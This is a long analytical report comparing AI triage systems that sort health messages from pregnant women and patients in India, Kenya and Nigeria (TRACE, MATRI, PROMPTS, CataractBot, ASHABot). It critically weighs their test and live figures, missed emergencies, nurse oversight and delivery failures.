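The first example is frightening because such high blood pressure in pregnancy can mean pre-eclampsia. The LLM interpreted the message correctly, but the woman went unflagged because of how Noora had enrolled her. An LLM that made the decision itself might have applied the rule loosely enough to include her. That flexibility may also explain why the LLM with written rules produced more correct flags and more false alarms than TRACE. A strict rule engine repeats an error like this until somebody corrects the rule, and then applies the correction consistently.

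Clinicians had added 48 rules by the time of the paper, about a fifth of the original number, without waiting for engineers. Noora treats this as evidence that it now corrects errors faster, which seems fair. According to the paper, clinicians can also add rules without causing regressions. A new rule can't change how the LLM reads a message, but if it marks more situations as emergencies it will raise more false alarms, so somebody still needs to count them. Adding a symptom is riskier because the LLM reads the symptom vocabulary, and a new entry could affect how it extracts other symptoms.

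The four examples were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show how common each cause is. If most of the 28 missed emergencies in the test came from narrow rules, clinicians could widen the rules in an afternoon, but mistranslations would be much harder to fix.

Because of its separate steps, TRACE costs about one and a half times as much to run as the LLM with the written rules. At the paper's prices, which leave out translation, the difference is 0.033 cents a message, or about $16 a month for 50,000 messages. This is very little compared with a nurse's wages, though the paper calls the cost a real obstacle to growth.

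### What the live figures can support

Between its launch in June and the publication of the paper in September 2026, TRACE triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%). Nurses overrode 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. They did not report more missed emergencies than before.

Nurses accepted 82% of the flags in live use, an excellent result if taken at face value, but only 62% of the flags in the test were correct. Precision should have been lower in live use, because emergencies seem to be rarer there. Nurses accepted emergency flags on about 15% of live messages, whereas 34% of test messages were emergencies.

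A firmer comparison uses the false-positive rate, the share of non-emergencies that the software flags. In the test it was 73 out of 280, or about 26%. At that rate, TRACE would flag at least 26% of live messages, even if none were emergencies, but it flagged 18.7%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval around the test figure runs from about 21% to 31%. The live messages must therefore differ from the test messages, perhaps because they include more plain questions about diet or vaccinations that are easy to recognize as non-emergencies. The 81% recall also comes from the test messages, so live recall could be higher or lower.

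Judging by the nurses' overrides, TRACE wrongly flags only about 4% of live non-emergencies. Easier messages probably explain part of the fall from 26%, and nurses accepting false alarms could explain the rest. Nurses see the flag before they decide, which encourages automation bias. Agreeing is also safer for a nurse with hundreds of messages to answer, because a woman may die if the nurse wrongly overrides a flag, while accepting a false one sends a family on a needless trip. The team did not use nurses' labels for the test because nurses under time pressure can make mistakes or depart from the protocol. It now plans to check how accurate the overrides are.

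Overrides are an even weaker measure of missed emergencies, because a miss is counted only if a nurse notices it and corrects the label. Noora's nurses also handle the unflagged messages, so they have a chance to catch what TRACE missed. But a nurse who trusts the software may read those messages less carefully and leave misses unnoticed and uncounted.

The claim that reported misses did not rise is also weaker than the test results would predict. In the test, TRACE missed 56% fewer emergencies than the original system. If it did equally well in live use, and nurses noticed a steady share of the misses, their reports should have fallen by more than half. Reports that stayed level would suggest that the live improvement was smaller or that nurses notice few of the misses. The paper gives no override rate for the original system, so no such comparison is possible for false alarms.

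Noora could measure misses directly by asking clinicians to label a random sample of unflagged messages without seeing TRACE's decision. If all the flags nurses accepted were correct, about 4% of unflagged messages would be emergencies at a live recall of 81%, compared with about 15% at the original system's recall of 56.5%. A sample of 300 messages would be enough to distinguish these rates. Clinicians have little time, and Noora's agreements with governments forbid it to send patient data to commercial labelling firms, but its clinicians labelled more than twice that many messages for the test.

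None of these figures measure whether patients reached care. Messages alone don't always get patients to care. The Agency Fund describes an earlier study in which brief messages correcting false beliefs about hypertension did not significantly increase follow-up visits. A nurse's personal referral may well be more persuasive. Noora plans a randomised trial of its WhatsApp chatbot that will measure patient outcomes.

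### Indian languages in Roman letters

TRACE translates messages first because most of Noora's users type Indian languages in Roman letters. In triage tests by Khullar and colleagues, Roman letters lowered LLMs' scores by up to 24 points, with the largest drop in Nepali. The researchers drew 3,153 messages from about 133,000 conversations at an Indian maternal health organisation and gave eight LLMs the same instructions and list of emergency symptoms. They scored the models with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall across all the triage labels.

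People who type in Roman letters might write about different problems, so the researchers tested the effect of script with the medical content held constant. They had GPT-4o translate 453 prompts from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations for testing LLMs, into six languages in both scripts. Five leading models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the Roman versions.

The kind of error a model makes matters more to patients than its score. On average, the four best models labelled 21.2% of emergencies in native script "non-emergency", compared with 15.3% of those in Roman script. They labelled Roman-script emergencies "too little information" more often (19.4%, against 11.9%). If a nurse follows up every message with that label, 85% of Roman-script emergencies reach her, compared with 79% of native-script ones. This advantage for Roman script disappears in a service where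 nobody follows up those messages.

The causes of the errors differ by language. The researchers had one model write out its reasoning and another judge whether the first had understood the patient. In Hindi, 73% of the errors on real Roman-script messages occurred when the model understood the message but misjudged its urgency. In Kannada, 81% occurred because the model misunderstood the message. TRACE addresses both kinds of error by translating messages, which can help with misunderstanding, and by using fixed rules instead of the LLM to judge urgency.

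It is unclear whether every message should be translated. GPT-4o's overall score on Roman-script messages rose from 75.9 to 78.9 when it worked from an English translation, and to 80.1 when it worked from a version in native script. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each message in native script and reasoned through it before choosing a label. Its overall score on Roman-script messages rose again, but its recall for emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it did this only for messages it had first found too vague, recall rose to 69.3%. TRACE uses a different model and translates into English, so it may not miss emergencies in this way. Noora's test can't resolve this, because all four systems worked from the same translations.

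Khullar and colleagues also estimate that Roman script could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at the partner organisation. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached since 2014 by the 56% of messages in Roman script and an average drop in score of 8.6%. This assumes that each person sends one message for triage and that a drop in score equals an error rate. Since many of the extra errors are non-emergencies that the models label too vague, the estimate is a poor guide to how many emergencies go unnoticed.

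### MATRI: a written warning in place of a nurse

MATRI, the Indian maternal-health chatbot that Jha and colleagues tested on 450 queries, answers women directly on WhatsApp. When it detects danger in a woman's message, it sends a warning that experts wrote in advance, without a clinician first reading her message. It sends an instruction to seek care immediately for a medical emergency, and helpline numbers for signs of suicidal thoughts or domestic violence.

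The software first checks whether the message concerns pregnancy, the period after birth or a newborn, and defaults to pregnancy if it finds no clue. It then searches for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "can't breathe", and ignores a match if a word like "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. This keeps "no heavy bleeding" from setting off an alarm. As described, the rule would also cancel the match in "I am not well, heavy bleeding".

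A message that matches no phrase goes through a second check, which compares its meaning with 22 descriptions of emergencies. A message with a similarity score of at least 0.50 counts as an immediate emergency, and one that scores from 0.30 up to 0.50 counts as a reason to seek care the same day. The developers have to choose these cut-offs by trial and judgement. They can't derive them from the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, because the scores are not probabilities.

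If neither check finds danger, an LLM drafts an answer from Indian health guidelines. It is instructed to begin with a label for the message's urgency. If it labels the message an immediate emergency, the woman receives the warning instead of the draft.

This last check, made after the LLM's draft, accounted for 160 of the 263 queries that MATRI escalated in the test. The phrase search and the comparison of meanings accounted for the other 103. Even if all 103 were correct, those two checks caught only 38% of the 270 urgent queries. Most escalations therefore depended on an LLM's judgement, which Noora wanted to move away from, rather than on the early checks that MATRI's designers describe as interpretable and predictable.

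The offline test results may not apply to the live service. Jha and colleagues ran those tests with GPT-4-Turbo, but the live version started with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a different LLM may label different messages as urgent.

MATRI escalated 97% of the immediate emergencies in the test and 80% of the cases that needed same-day care. Its overall recall was 88.5% and its precision 90.9%, compared with 81% and 62% for TRACE, but the two tests are hardly comparable because MATRI's queries were based on invented patients and TRACE's came from real families. The services also define emergencies differently. Reduced fetal movement in late pregnancy calls for same-day care under MATRI's rules and immediate attention under Noora's, which have no middle category.

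Three maternal-health experts also reviewed MATRI's responses to real questions from an existing service. MATRI answered 17 of the 781 questions with a prepared template, and the experts judged 15 of these decisions correct, including all four emergency warnings. The other two were needless refusals to answer. The experts checked every template response but only a small sample of the rest, so the review can't be used to estimate how many emergencies MATRI missed. Noora's overrides have the same limitation. MATRI sent a template for 2% of real messages, while TRACE flags nearly 19%. This may be partly because Noora's patients have recently been in hospital and some have high-risk pregnancies, but MATRI may also be missing more cases.

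A randomised pilot of the live version began in February 2026. Half of the new users got MATRI, and the other half got an older system that matches questions to prepared answers. The analysis covers about 15,000 people in each group over their first 14 days. A slightly larger share of MATRI users sent at least one substantive message (21.4%, against 20.2%), and they kept writing for longer, so MATRI received 1.57 times as many messages per person. The ratio was about the same for messages about a specific symptom or condition (0.376 per person, against 0.239).

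When users send more messages about symptoms, MATRI can both catch and miss more emergencies. For every 10,000 users, it has to judge about 1,400 more of these messages in two weeks than the older system, without a nurse to correct it. Staff review conversations every week for missed emergencies, which can improve the rules but comes too late for a woman who is bleeding. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot measures behaviour and not health. It doesn't show whether the women who received a warning went to a hospital or could even read it. The first templates were only in English, though some users write in Hindi and Assamese.

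## PROMPTS in Kenya: a text-message help desk for pregnant women

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. Software answers most of their questions, and nurses phone the women whose messages suggest danger. Jacaranda Health, the non-profit that runs it, enrols women mainly at public clinics. The service works on basic phones and doesn't require mobile data.

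### From reminders to a help desk

The help desk began by accident. Jacaranda meant to send one-way texts but created a line that could receive replies, and found out when mothers began texting questions, according to Alramamneh's *Technology in support of maternity*. At first, a single agent sorted and answered up to 100 questions a day, according to AWS (2025), the Amazon cloud business that supplies the service's infrastructure. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that about 15,000 questions were arriving every day by September 2026.

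Jacaranda's first AI system dates from 2018 or 2019; sources differ. It sorted messages by urgency and let the service send pre-written replies. It used Google Translate to turn every message into English, which was a poor fit for women who mix English and Swahili in the same text.

### TRIM-AI, the classifier of 2022

In June 2022 Jacaranda began using TRIM-AI, which it had built with Pennsylvania State University. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the method in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*. They started with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in 100 languages, and continued its training on 939,819 unlabelled PROMPTS messages so that it could learn how the women write. They then used messages that help-desk agents had labelled to teach it to sort messages into 58 topics, or "intents", such as bleeding or back pain.

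TRIM-AI estimates the probability that a message is about each topic, then averages the risk scores that experts assigned to the topics, weighted by those probabilities. If a message has a 20% chance of being about heavy bleeding, which has a risk score of 100, and an 80% chance of being about diet, which has a score of 5, its overall score is 24. If the experts' scores are proportional to the harm of a miss, this average measures the expected harm of leaving the message unanswered, which is a sensible way to order a queue. But it can't treat a combination of symptoms as worse than each symptom alone, whereas the rules in Noora Health's TRACE do.

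On held-out messages, TRIM-AI had a weighted F1 score of 0.774, compared with 0.671 for the older system. The further training on mixed-language messages contributed little to this gain, since the same model scored 0.762 without it.

The results on urgent topics are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't report recall for individual topics. When TRIM-AI labelled a message as being about bleeding, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the older system. For fever in a baby, the figures were 78% and 49%. These figures measure precision, so they don't show what share of messages about bleeding TRIM-AI missed.

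Jacaranda also compared the two systems in live use for two weeks, randomly assigning 5,323 messages between them. If a system was more than 75% confident of the topic, it sent a fixed reply that clinicians had vetted, with separate versions for pregnant women and women who had given birth. It then asked whether the reply had answered the question. The system closed the case if the user said "yes" and alerted the help desk if she said anything else or didn't respond.

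Zhang and colleagues treat a higher share of "yes" replies as evidence of better predictions, and report a 40% advantage for TRIM-AI on questions about jaundice in babies. But the 5,323 messages covered 58 topics, an average of only about 46 messages per topic for each system, and the paper highlights the five topics on which TRIM-AI did best. A "yes" is also weak evidence of safety, because a woman who was wrongly reassured by a reply will probably say that it answered her question.

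A more basic problem with the 75% rule was that it measured the software's confidence in its choice of topic, not how dangerous the topic was. High confidence that a message was about jaundice was a reason to involve a nurse quickly, but in this test it triggered an automatic reply.

### Which answers no human reads first

In 2024 Jacaranda completed a new version built around an LLM. Alramamneh calls the model UlizaLlama, and The Agency Fund calls the customised version behind the help desk UlizaMama. The 2024 model was based on Meta's Llama 3 and trained on more than a million health questions and answers. The model has since changed again. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, a 2026 competition entry, describes a system based on Gemma, Google's family of open models.

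The software now flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. Jay Patel, Jacaranda's director of technology, told NPR that these skip the rest of the AI and go into a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. The LLM answers common questions directly. Staff take over when its confidence in an answer is low, or when a woman says the answer didn't help.

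This is safer in one way than the 2022 arrangement, because danger now takes priority over the software's confidence. But an LLM now writes new replies, which is riskier than using the old system's automatic replies, all of which clinicians had vetted. NPR quotes Jacaranda's director of programmes in Kenya as saying that staff audit the quality of the answers, but a routine answer appears to reach the woman before anyone has read it.

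The nurses probably don't have time to read the unflagged messages. Eighteen nurses cover the service day and night. If each works five eight-hour shifts a week, together they provide about 103 hours a day. If they spent all that time reading the 13,950 or so daily unflagged messages and their answers, they would have 27 seconds for each pair and no time for phone calls. There are also about 1,050 flagged messages a day, which would get just under six minutes each if the nurses did nothing else.

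Slow human replies have already pushed Jacaranda towards more automation. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) reports that in 2024 the organisation noticed that some mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were repeats, sent because the help desk took too long to answer questions that the model couldn't. The repeats presumably lengthened the queue. Jacaranda trained the model to answer questions on more topics, and response times fell. This helps everyone in the queue, but it also means that a person sees fewer of the doubtful messages.

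The published figures for automation vary. AWS says the model can answer 70% of questions. Alramamneh reports Jacaranda's estimate that the program makes errors in 30% of cases but does not define an error, so the 30% may include questions that the program passed to staff. None of these accounts gives the share of urgent messages that the current software fails to flag, which is the most important figure for triage.

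A funder's success story about PROMPTS shows how the service might miss a danger sign. In IDRC's *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, a woman in her last trimester reported headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs, and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Her symptoms may have been harmless, but they can also be signs of pre-eclampsia. "I never knew dehydration could cause such symptoms," she said afterwards. If the service had asked whether it had answered her question, she would probably have said yes. Someone from PROMPTS did phone her, but the story leaves out how soon.

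AWS describes a case with a better outcome, in which the software flagged a message about severe headaches and blurred vision from a woman with a history of stillbirth. Staff urged her to get care, she went to hospital at once, and she had a healthy baby a few weeks later. Her symptoms were more distinctive than those of the woman with swollen legs, which may be why the software caught them.

### The trial in 40 facilities

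The best evidence on PROMPTS comes from a cluster randomised trial reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 facilities in eight counties. They invited women to join PROMPTS at half of the facilities, chosen at random, and did not introduce it at the others. Late in pregnancy, 85% of the women surveyed from the PROMPTS facilities said they had received pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% from the other facilities.

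The researchers phoned women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. They grouped the answers into six indices and measured effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the women's scores varied. Every effect was small by that measure.

| Index | Effect in SD (95% interval) | Example: control group → PROMPTS group |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | Questions on danger signs in pregnancy answered correctly: 67% → 71% |
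| Preparation for birth | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | Arrived less than two hours before the birth: 25% → 22% |
| Routine care | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.11) | Had the recommended postnatal visits: 41% → 48% |
| Care for danger signs | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) | Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy: 54% → 56% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) | Talked or sang to the baby often: 82% → 88% |
| Content of postnatal care | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | Mother had a physical examination: 54% → 61% |

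Five of the six indices improved, but the one most closely related to escalation, care for danger signs, did not. Women in the PROMPTS group were 2.1 percentage points more likely to seek care for their own danger signs after the birth, but the differences in care for danger signs during pregnancy and in newborns could be due to chance.

These results don't show that the help desk fails in emergencies. The danger-sign percentages are shares of all the women surveyed, including those who had no danger signs, so even a large benefit for the few women in danger would barely change them. The outcomes were also self-reported, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

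The trial also doesn't show that the help desk works, because it tested the whole service, and the scheduled messages and appointment reminders could have produced all of the gains. The researchers didn't check the women's texts for emergencies that the software had missed, so the results could have been the same whether it missed 1% of emergencies or 30%. Recruitment ended in December 2021, when the women were 30 weeks pregnant on average, so most of them had probably completed the final survey before TRIM-AI went live in June 2022, and all of them had done so well before the LLM was introduced.

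A smaller, less reliable study, *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* (Ochieng’, Hariharan and colleagues, 2024), compared enrolled and unenrolled women in two informal settlements in Nairobi. According to its abstract, enrolled women were 2.28 times as likely to complete four antenatal visits. In the results, however, 2.28 is the odds ratio for attending any antenatal care. The odds ratio for four visits was 1.38, which could easily be due to chance. Women who choose to enrol may also be more inclined to seek care anyway.

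### From the phone call to the hospital

Jacaranda's figures for the later steps of the handoff are encouraging but poorly documented. Vatsa and colleagues write that agents respond to high-priority messages within a minute. Medical Xpress' *New AI tool helps provide better care to pregnant women in Kenya* (2023) repeats Jacaranda's report that an agent calls within an hour and that 85% of mothers in "identified cases" go to hospital. Both times could be right if agents text first and call later. An hour may be acceptable for a baby with mild jaundice but is too long for a woman who is bleeding heavily.

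The 85% would be an excellent result, compared with under half in the study by Judson and colleagues, but the figure depends on who counts as an identified case. If a fifth of flagged women never answered the phone and Jacaranda left them out, the share of all flagged women who reached hospital would be between 68%, if none of those left out went, and 88%, if all of them did. AI4D's *PROMPTS*, a funder's page, reports that 90% of high-risk cases were "successfully routed to hospital care", which could mean that the women arrived or only that someone told them to go. Williams lists referral success among the measures Jacaranda tracks but gives no figure for it.

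A call lets a nurse ask about things a woman didn't think to mention. A support worker told Alramamneh about a woman, seven months pregnant, who had been losing a lot of blood for three days and thought it was normal. A chatbot can reinforce that mistake. When Mittal and colleagues tested a Kenyan chatbot, it reassured a simulated woman who was bleeding at 18 weeks.

But the nurse has to reach the woman by phone. In the trial, 90% of the women had their own phone and the rest used someone else's. The 90% figure probably overstates phone ownership among Kenyan mothers, because the researchers excluded women with no access to a phone. If flagged women are similar to those in the trial, about one call in ten goes to someone else's phone.

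Getting to care was a bigger obstacle. Of the women in the trial, 31% had no access to a motor vehicle for the trip to hospital, and only 27% could easily find 2,000 shillings (just under $20) if someone in the household needed treatment. All of them had already reached a clinic for antenatal care, so women who never attend are likely to be worse off. In Makueni County, rain can cut off some homes for a week or two. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes a partnership with Rescue.co in Kakamega County to improve referrals and connect women to emergency transport.

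The hospital must also be able to treat her. Alramamneh found only four gynaecologists in all of Makueni. Jacaranda has held back from Kenya's northern counties partly because they have too few facilities to refer women to. Delays in deciding to seek care, which PROMPTS is designed to reduce, play a part in only about a third of maternal deaths in Kenya.

### When a follow-up message doesn't arrive

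Services often send follow-up messages to check whether a woman has acted on earlier advice, or to offer her another chance to speak to someone. On WhatsApp, these messages can fail because an organisation can send freely worded messages only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, WhatsApp delivers only templates that its owner, Meta, has approved in advance.

Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues (2026), in *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints*, measured the effect on a maternal health chatbot run by HelpMum Africa, a Nigerian non-profit. Of the 98,607 messages the chatbot sent to 3,696 mothers, 21.8% failed. None of the 35,500 freely worded messages sent inside the 24-hour window failed, while 98.6% of those known to have been sent outside it did. The failure rate rose abruptly 24 hours after a mother last wrote, from none of the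 114 messages sent in the six hours before that point to 72 of the 79 sent in the six hours after it.

The worst failure was in the handoff. Once a week, the chatbot sent each mother a pregnancy guide, followed a second later by an offer to speak with a medical professional. The guide was an approved template, so it could arrive at any time. The offer was not a template, so it could arrive only while the messaging window was open, and only a message from the mother reopens that window. As a result, 4,654 of 4,869 offers (95.6%) failed. Someone counting replies could not tell mothers who never received the offer from those who declined it.

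The rule lets a service answer a woman who has just described an emergency, but it can block a later follow-up. Suppose she reports bleeding on Monday evening and the service tells her to go to hospital. If she doesn't write again, a freely worded message on Wednesday asking whether she went will not reach her.

Waiting for a mother to write first is a poor alternative, since the median gap between conversations was 51 days. Adepoju and colleagues estimate that an approved template would have delivered the offer to 81 to 87 of every 100 mothers whose window appeared closed. Waiting up to a week for them to write would have reached about 17, and adding a reply button to the weekly guide about 12. These estimates assume that Meta would approve the template and that it would arrive as reliably as existing ones. The figures are for deliveries, not conversations with a clinician.

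PROMPTS avoids the 24-hour rule by using SMS, although Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* notes that it could switch to WhatsApp. Noora Health and MATRI already depend on WhatsApp. Templates would not fully solve the problem. In the Nigerian data, 27% of templates failed when the logs had no earlier message from the mother, possibly because many of those numbers were no longer on WhatsApp. A service would need another way to reach those women, such as a phone call or a visit from a health worker.

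## CataractBot and ASHABot in India: experts who check or supply the answers

PROMPTS can answer a routine question before staff have read it. CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for people having cataract surgery in Bangalore, also answers first, but hospital staff then check what it sent. ASHABot, which runs on the same open-source software, serves community health workers in Rajasthan and sends nurses only the questions it can't answer. Developers designed both chatbots to provide information, and neither has a fast route for emergencies, but patients and health workers still describe symptoms to them.

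### How CataractBot checks its answers

Microsoft Research and Sankara Eye Hospital built CataractBot for patients and their attendants, who are usually relatives (Ramjee, Sachdeva and colleagues, *CataractBot*, 2024). GPT-4 sorts each message into a medical question, a logistical question or small talk. To answer a question, the software finds the three most relevant passages in documents that hospital staff chose, and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. If the passages don't contain an answer, the chatbot replies that it doesn't know. The user gets the reply within about ten seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has verified it.

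The patient's surgeon receives each medical question with CataractBot's answer and taps "yes" or "no" to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. Patient coordinators do the same for logistical questions. A "yes" changes the question mark on the answer to a green tick, and the user gets a notification. A "no" changes it to a red cross, and the user gets a message to wait. The surgeon then types a rough correction, GPT-4 merges it with the original answer, and the user receives the new version with a green tick. The surgeon doesn't see the merged version.

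If the surgeon hasn't responded after three hours, the software also sends the question to a second doctor. It reminds both after six hours. Each evening a senior surgeon receives the day's corrections, decides which would apply to other patients, and edits them. The software adds these to the hospital's documents overnight and gives them priority over the older material.

The developers considered holding back every answer until an expert had approved it. They decided against this because patients might phone the hospital repeatedly or search online while they waited.

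### Twenty-four weeks of use

Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues followed the service for 24 weeks (*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, 2024). The hospital registered 550 people, of whom 318 sent at least one message. Five doctors and two coordinators handled their 1,797 questions. The counts below come from a journal article on the same deployment, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025).

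| Type of reply | Total | Expert approved | Expert rejected | Expert never responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical "I don't know" | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical answer | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
| Logistical "I don't know" | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |

The 112 rejected medical answers, about one in ten of the total, matter most for safety because an "I don't know" is unlikely to mislead anyone. Most corrections added missing information. Fewer than one in ten fixed a wrong fact, often because the surgeon preferred different advice. The researchers found only five answers with invented content. In one worrying case, a patient wrote just "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports and would take all necessary precautions.

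Checking took 160 minutes on average. The software sends a medical question to a second doctor only after three hours, and it did so for 52% of medical questions, so about half of them took longer than average. Once an expert rejected an answer, the correction followed in under two minutes on average, so nearly all of the delay was spent waiting for an expert to look at the answer. Experts rejected 319 answers but wrote only 301 corrections. In the other 18 cases, eight of them medical, the chatbot asked the user to wait for a correction that never came.

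The share of answers that experts approved rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the growing store of corrections reduced the experts' workload. It probably did reduce the time they spent writing corrections, by about half an hour per hundred answers, since 19 fewer needed correcting and each correction took under two minutes. But the experts still had to read every answer, and the study had no control group for comparing their total workload.

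That workload was small to begin with, at about 11 questions a day shared among seven people. One doctor in an earlier pilot estimated that each check took 15 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, checking the 50,000 queries Noora Health receives in a month would take 278 hours, even if no answer needed correcting.

Approvals can also rise because doctors get used to tapping "yes". In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they gave nine Sankara surgeons 144 questions from the deployment. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an LLM's draft, and a third told the LLM what to change. When surgeons edited the drafts themselves, they changed only 34 of the 144. One left in the advice that a patient could wash their hair after a week because it was "not completely wrong", although he would have said two weeks.

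But the drafts they accepted were mostly good. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch and seven of the edited drafts as harmful. They also rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete, perhaps partly because these were almost four times as long. The experiment used common questions about cataract surgery, so it is weak evidence about whether a surgeon in a hurry would notice that a reassuring answer had missed an emergency.

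### Before the doctor looks

A three-hour delay can matter for a question about medicines, though it rarely does for one about food. One relative in the pilot pointed out that a patient needs eye drops every two hours, so a verified answer about the drops is useless if it takes longer than that. Some users searched Google to check the first answer while they waited.

Urgent symptoms are the most serious problem. Severe pain or worsening vision after cataract surgery can mean an infection inside the eye, which can destroy its sight within days. When one relative in the pilot asked about pain after the operation, CataractBot replied that the patient should report to a doctor immediately. That was good advice, but the software had classified the message simply as a medical question. Even if the advice had been wrong, the message would have reached the surgeon no sooner than a question about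 yoga. Ramjee and colleagues report that surgeons rarely looked at their phones on operating days, and one had more than 5,000 unread WhatsApp messages.

The green tick may also lead patients to wait for a reply when they should be phoning the hospital, if they believe their surgeon is reading their messages. The tick was the main reason users trusted the service. Most of those interviewed understood that busy doctors would check answers when they could, but four used CataractBot as a direct line to the staff, including one who asked a doctor to call.

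A doctor who opens an urgent message promptly still can't easily ask the user about it. About 9% of corrections in the longer study were questions to the user, such as asking what the message meant. The chatbot couldn't follow a conversation over several turns, so users who supplied the missing details got another "I don't know". People who spoke their questions were more likely to need a doctor's help, because the chatbot had no answer for 27% of voice messages, compared with 13% of all questions.

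These weaknesses matter more as the design spreads to other illnesses. Microsoft's *HealthBots* describes versions for diabetic eye disease and for cancer, where a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency. Ramjee and colleagues suggest that a service for cancer patients might send only answers that an expert has approved. This would stop patients from acting on a wrong answer, but someone with a fever could wait hours for any advice. A separate check for emergencies, like the one Noora Health runs on every message, would help whether or not experts approve answers first.

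### When a correction is stored

A correction added to the hospital's documents can reach every later patient who asks the same question. In the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and CataractBot gave it to three users before somebody fixed it. A wrong number could be disastrous for a patient in an emergency.

Some corrections to CataractBot came from doctors disagreeing with each other. One doctor approved the chatbot's advice to wait ten days before washing the hair, and another corrected it to two weeks. The senior surgeon stored the correction too. After that, the chatbot's answer varied between "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days", and doctors kept changing it to whatever they preferred.

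Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each doctor a separate section of the stored advice. That would work for questions about washing hair, where both answers are probably safe. For urgent symptoms, the hospital would do better to agree on one rule, because a second doctor takes over after three hours and may not share the first one's preferences.

### ASHABot: nurses for the missing answers

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), local volunteers who receive three or four weeks of initial training and visit families at home. Auxiliary nurse-midwives, who train for 18 months, supervise them. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) tested the chatbot with 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives for 107 days. They worked with Khushi Baby, a non-profit that already supplied the workers with phones.

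ASHABot answers questions using government guidelines and training manuals. If it finds an answer, it sends it to the ASHA immediately without a nurse checking it, though the researchers monitored conversations during the trial. If it finds no answer, it tells her so and, if she asked by voice message, also shows her the transcription so she can check for transcription errors.

The software then sends the question to several nurses. Because the nurses have limited training, it waits for at least three relevant replies before GPT-4 identifies the most common answer and sends it to the ASHA. If there are too few replies or a tie, the software asks more nurses. Doctors on the research team approve the nurses' answers before the software can reuse them.

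This arrangement hardly worked. The ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions. ASHABot answered 1,348 and passed the other 264 to the nurses. The nurses' joint answer came back for only 19 of these, after an average of 59 hours. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere. An answer that late would also have fallen outside WhatsApp's 24-hour window unless the ASHA had written again in the meantime.

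To get those 19 answers, the software sent the nurses 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to only 1,491. They received no pay for answering, and some found the questions too basic. Others feared leaving a written record that they didn't know something. A question about a dose might not specify whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the nurses couldn't ask for details. One nurse left a question about walking in pregnancy unanswered because the advice depends on whether the pregnancy is high-risk. Her caution was sensible, but the software couldn't distinguish it from being too busy to reply.

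The researchers attribute the missing answers to too few replies, an average of 2.28 per question. But the number of replies varied widely, so many more than 19 questions probably had three or more. Disagreement among nurses or unusable replies may therefore explain part of the failure. Accepting two replies instead of three would have produced more answers, but not when the two nurses disagreed.

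Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports that the service has grown since the trial, registering 869 ASHAs and handling more than 24,000 messages. If nurses were needed as often as in the trial, about 3,600 of those messages would have required one. The article says nurses' answers arrive "within hours", which would be much faster than in the trial, but it gives no measured response time.

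An "I don't know" from a chatbot is fairly safe if it leads the health worker to ask someone else. One ASHA accidentally gave infants too much iron syrup and asked ASHABot what to do. It had no answer, so she asked a more senior health worker, who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm.

ASHABot sends a question to a nurse when its manuals lack an answer, not when a patient is at risk, so the questions it answers itself can involve more risk to patients than the ones it sends on. One ASHA asked by voice about a newborn's slow breathing, and the software transcribed "breathing" as "mother-in-law". GPT-4 worked out what she probably meant and gave advice, so the question never went to a nurse. The 264 questions that did go to nurses included one about exercise in pregnancy, from an ASHA who practised yoga and was curious.

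### How much the health workers trusted it

ASHAs said they benefited from being able to ask questions at night or on the bus, without waiting for a nurse or fearing a scolding for not knowing something basic. Some asked about vaginal discharge and other subjects they were too embarrassed to raise with a male doctor. One ASHA used the chatbot's explanation to reassure two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning.

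This privacy can also keep a mistake from reaching a supervisor. In a crowded clinic, one ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot, which told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved and said she would otherwise have gone back to the babies' homes repeatedly to check on them. The advice may have been correct, but it led her to forgo visits at which she might have noticed a reaction.

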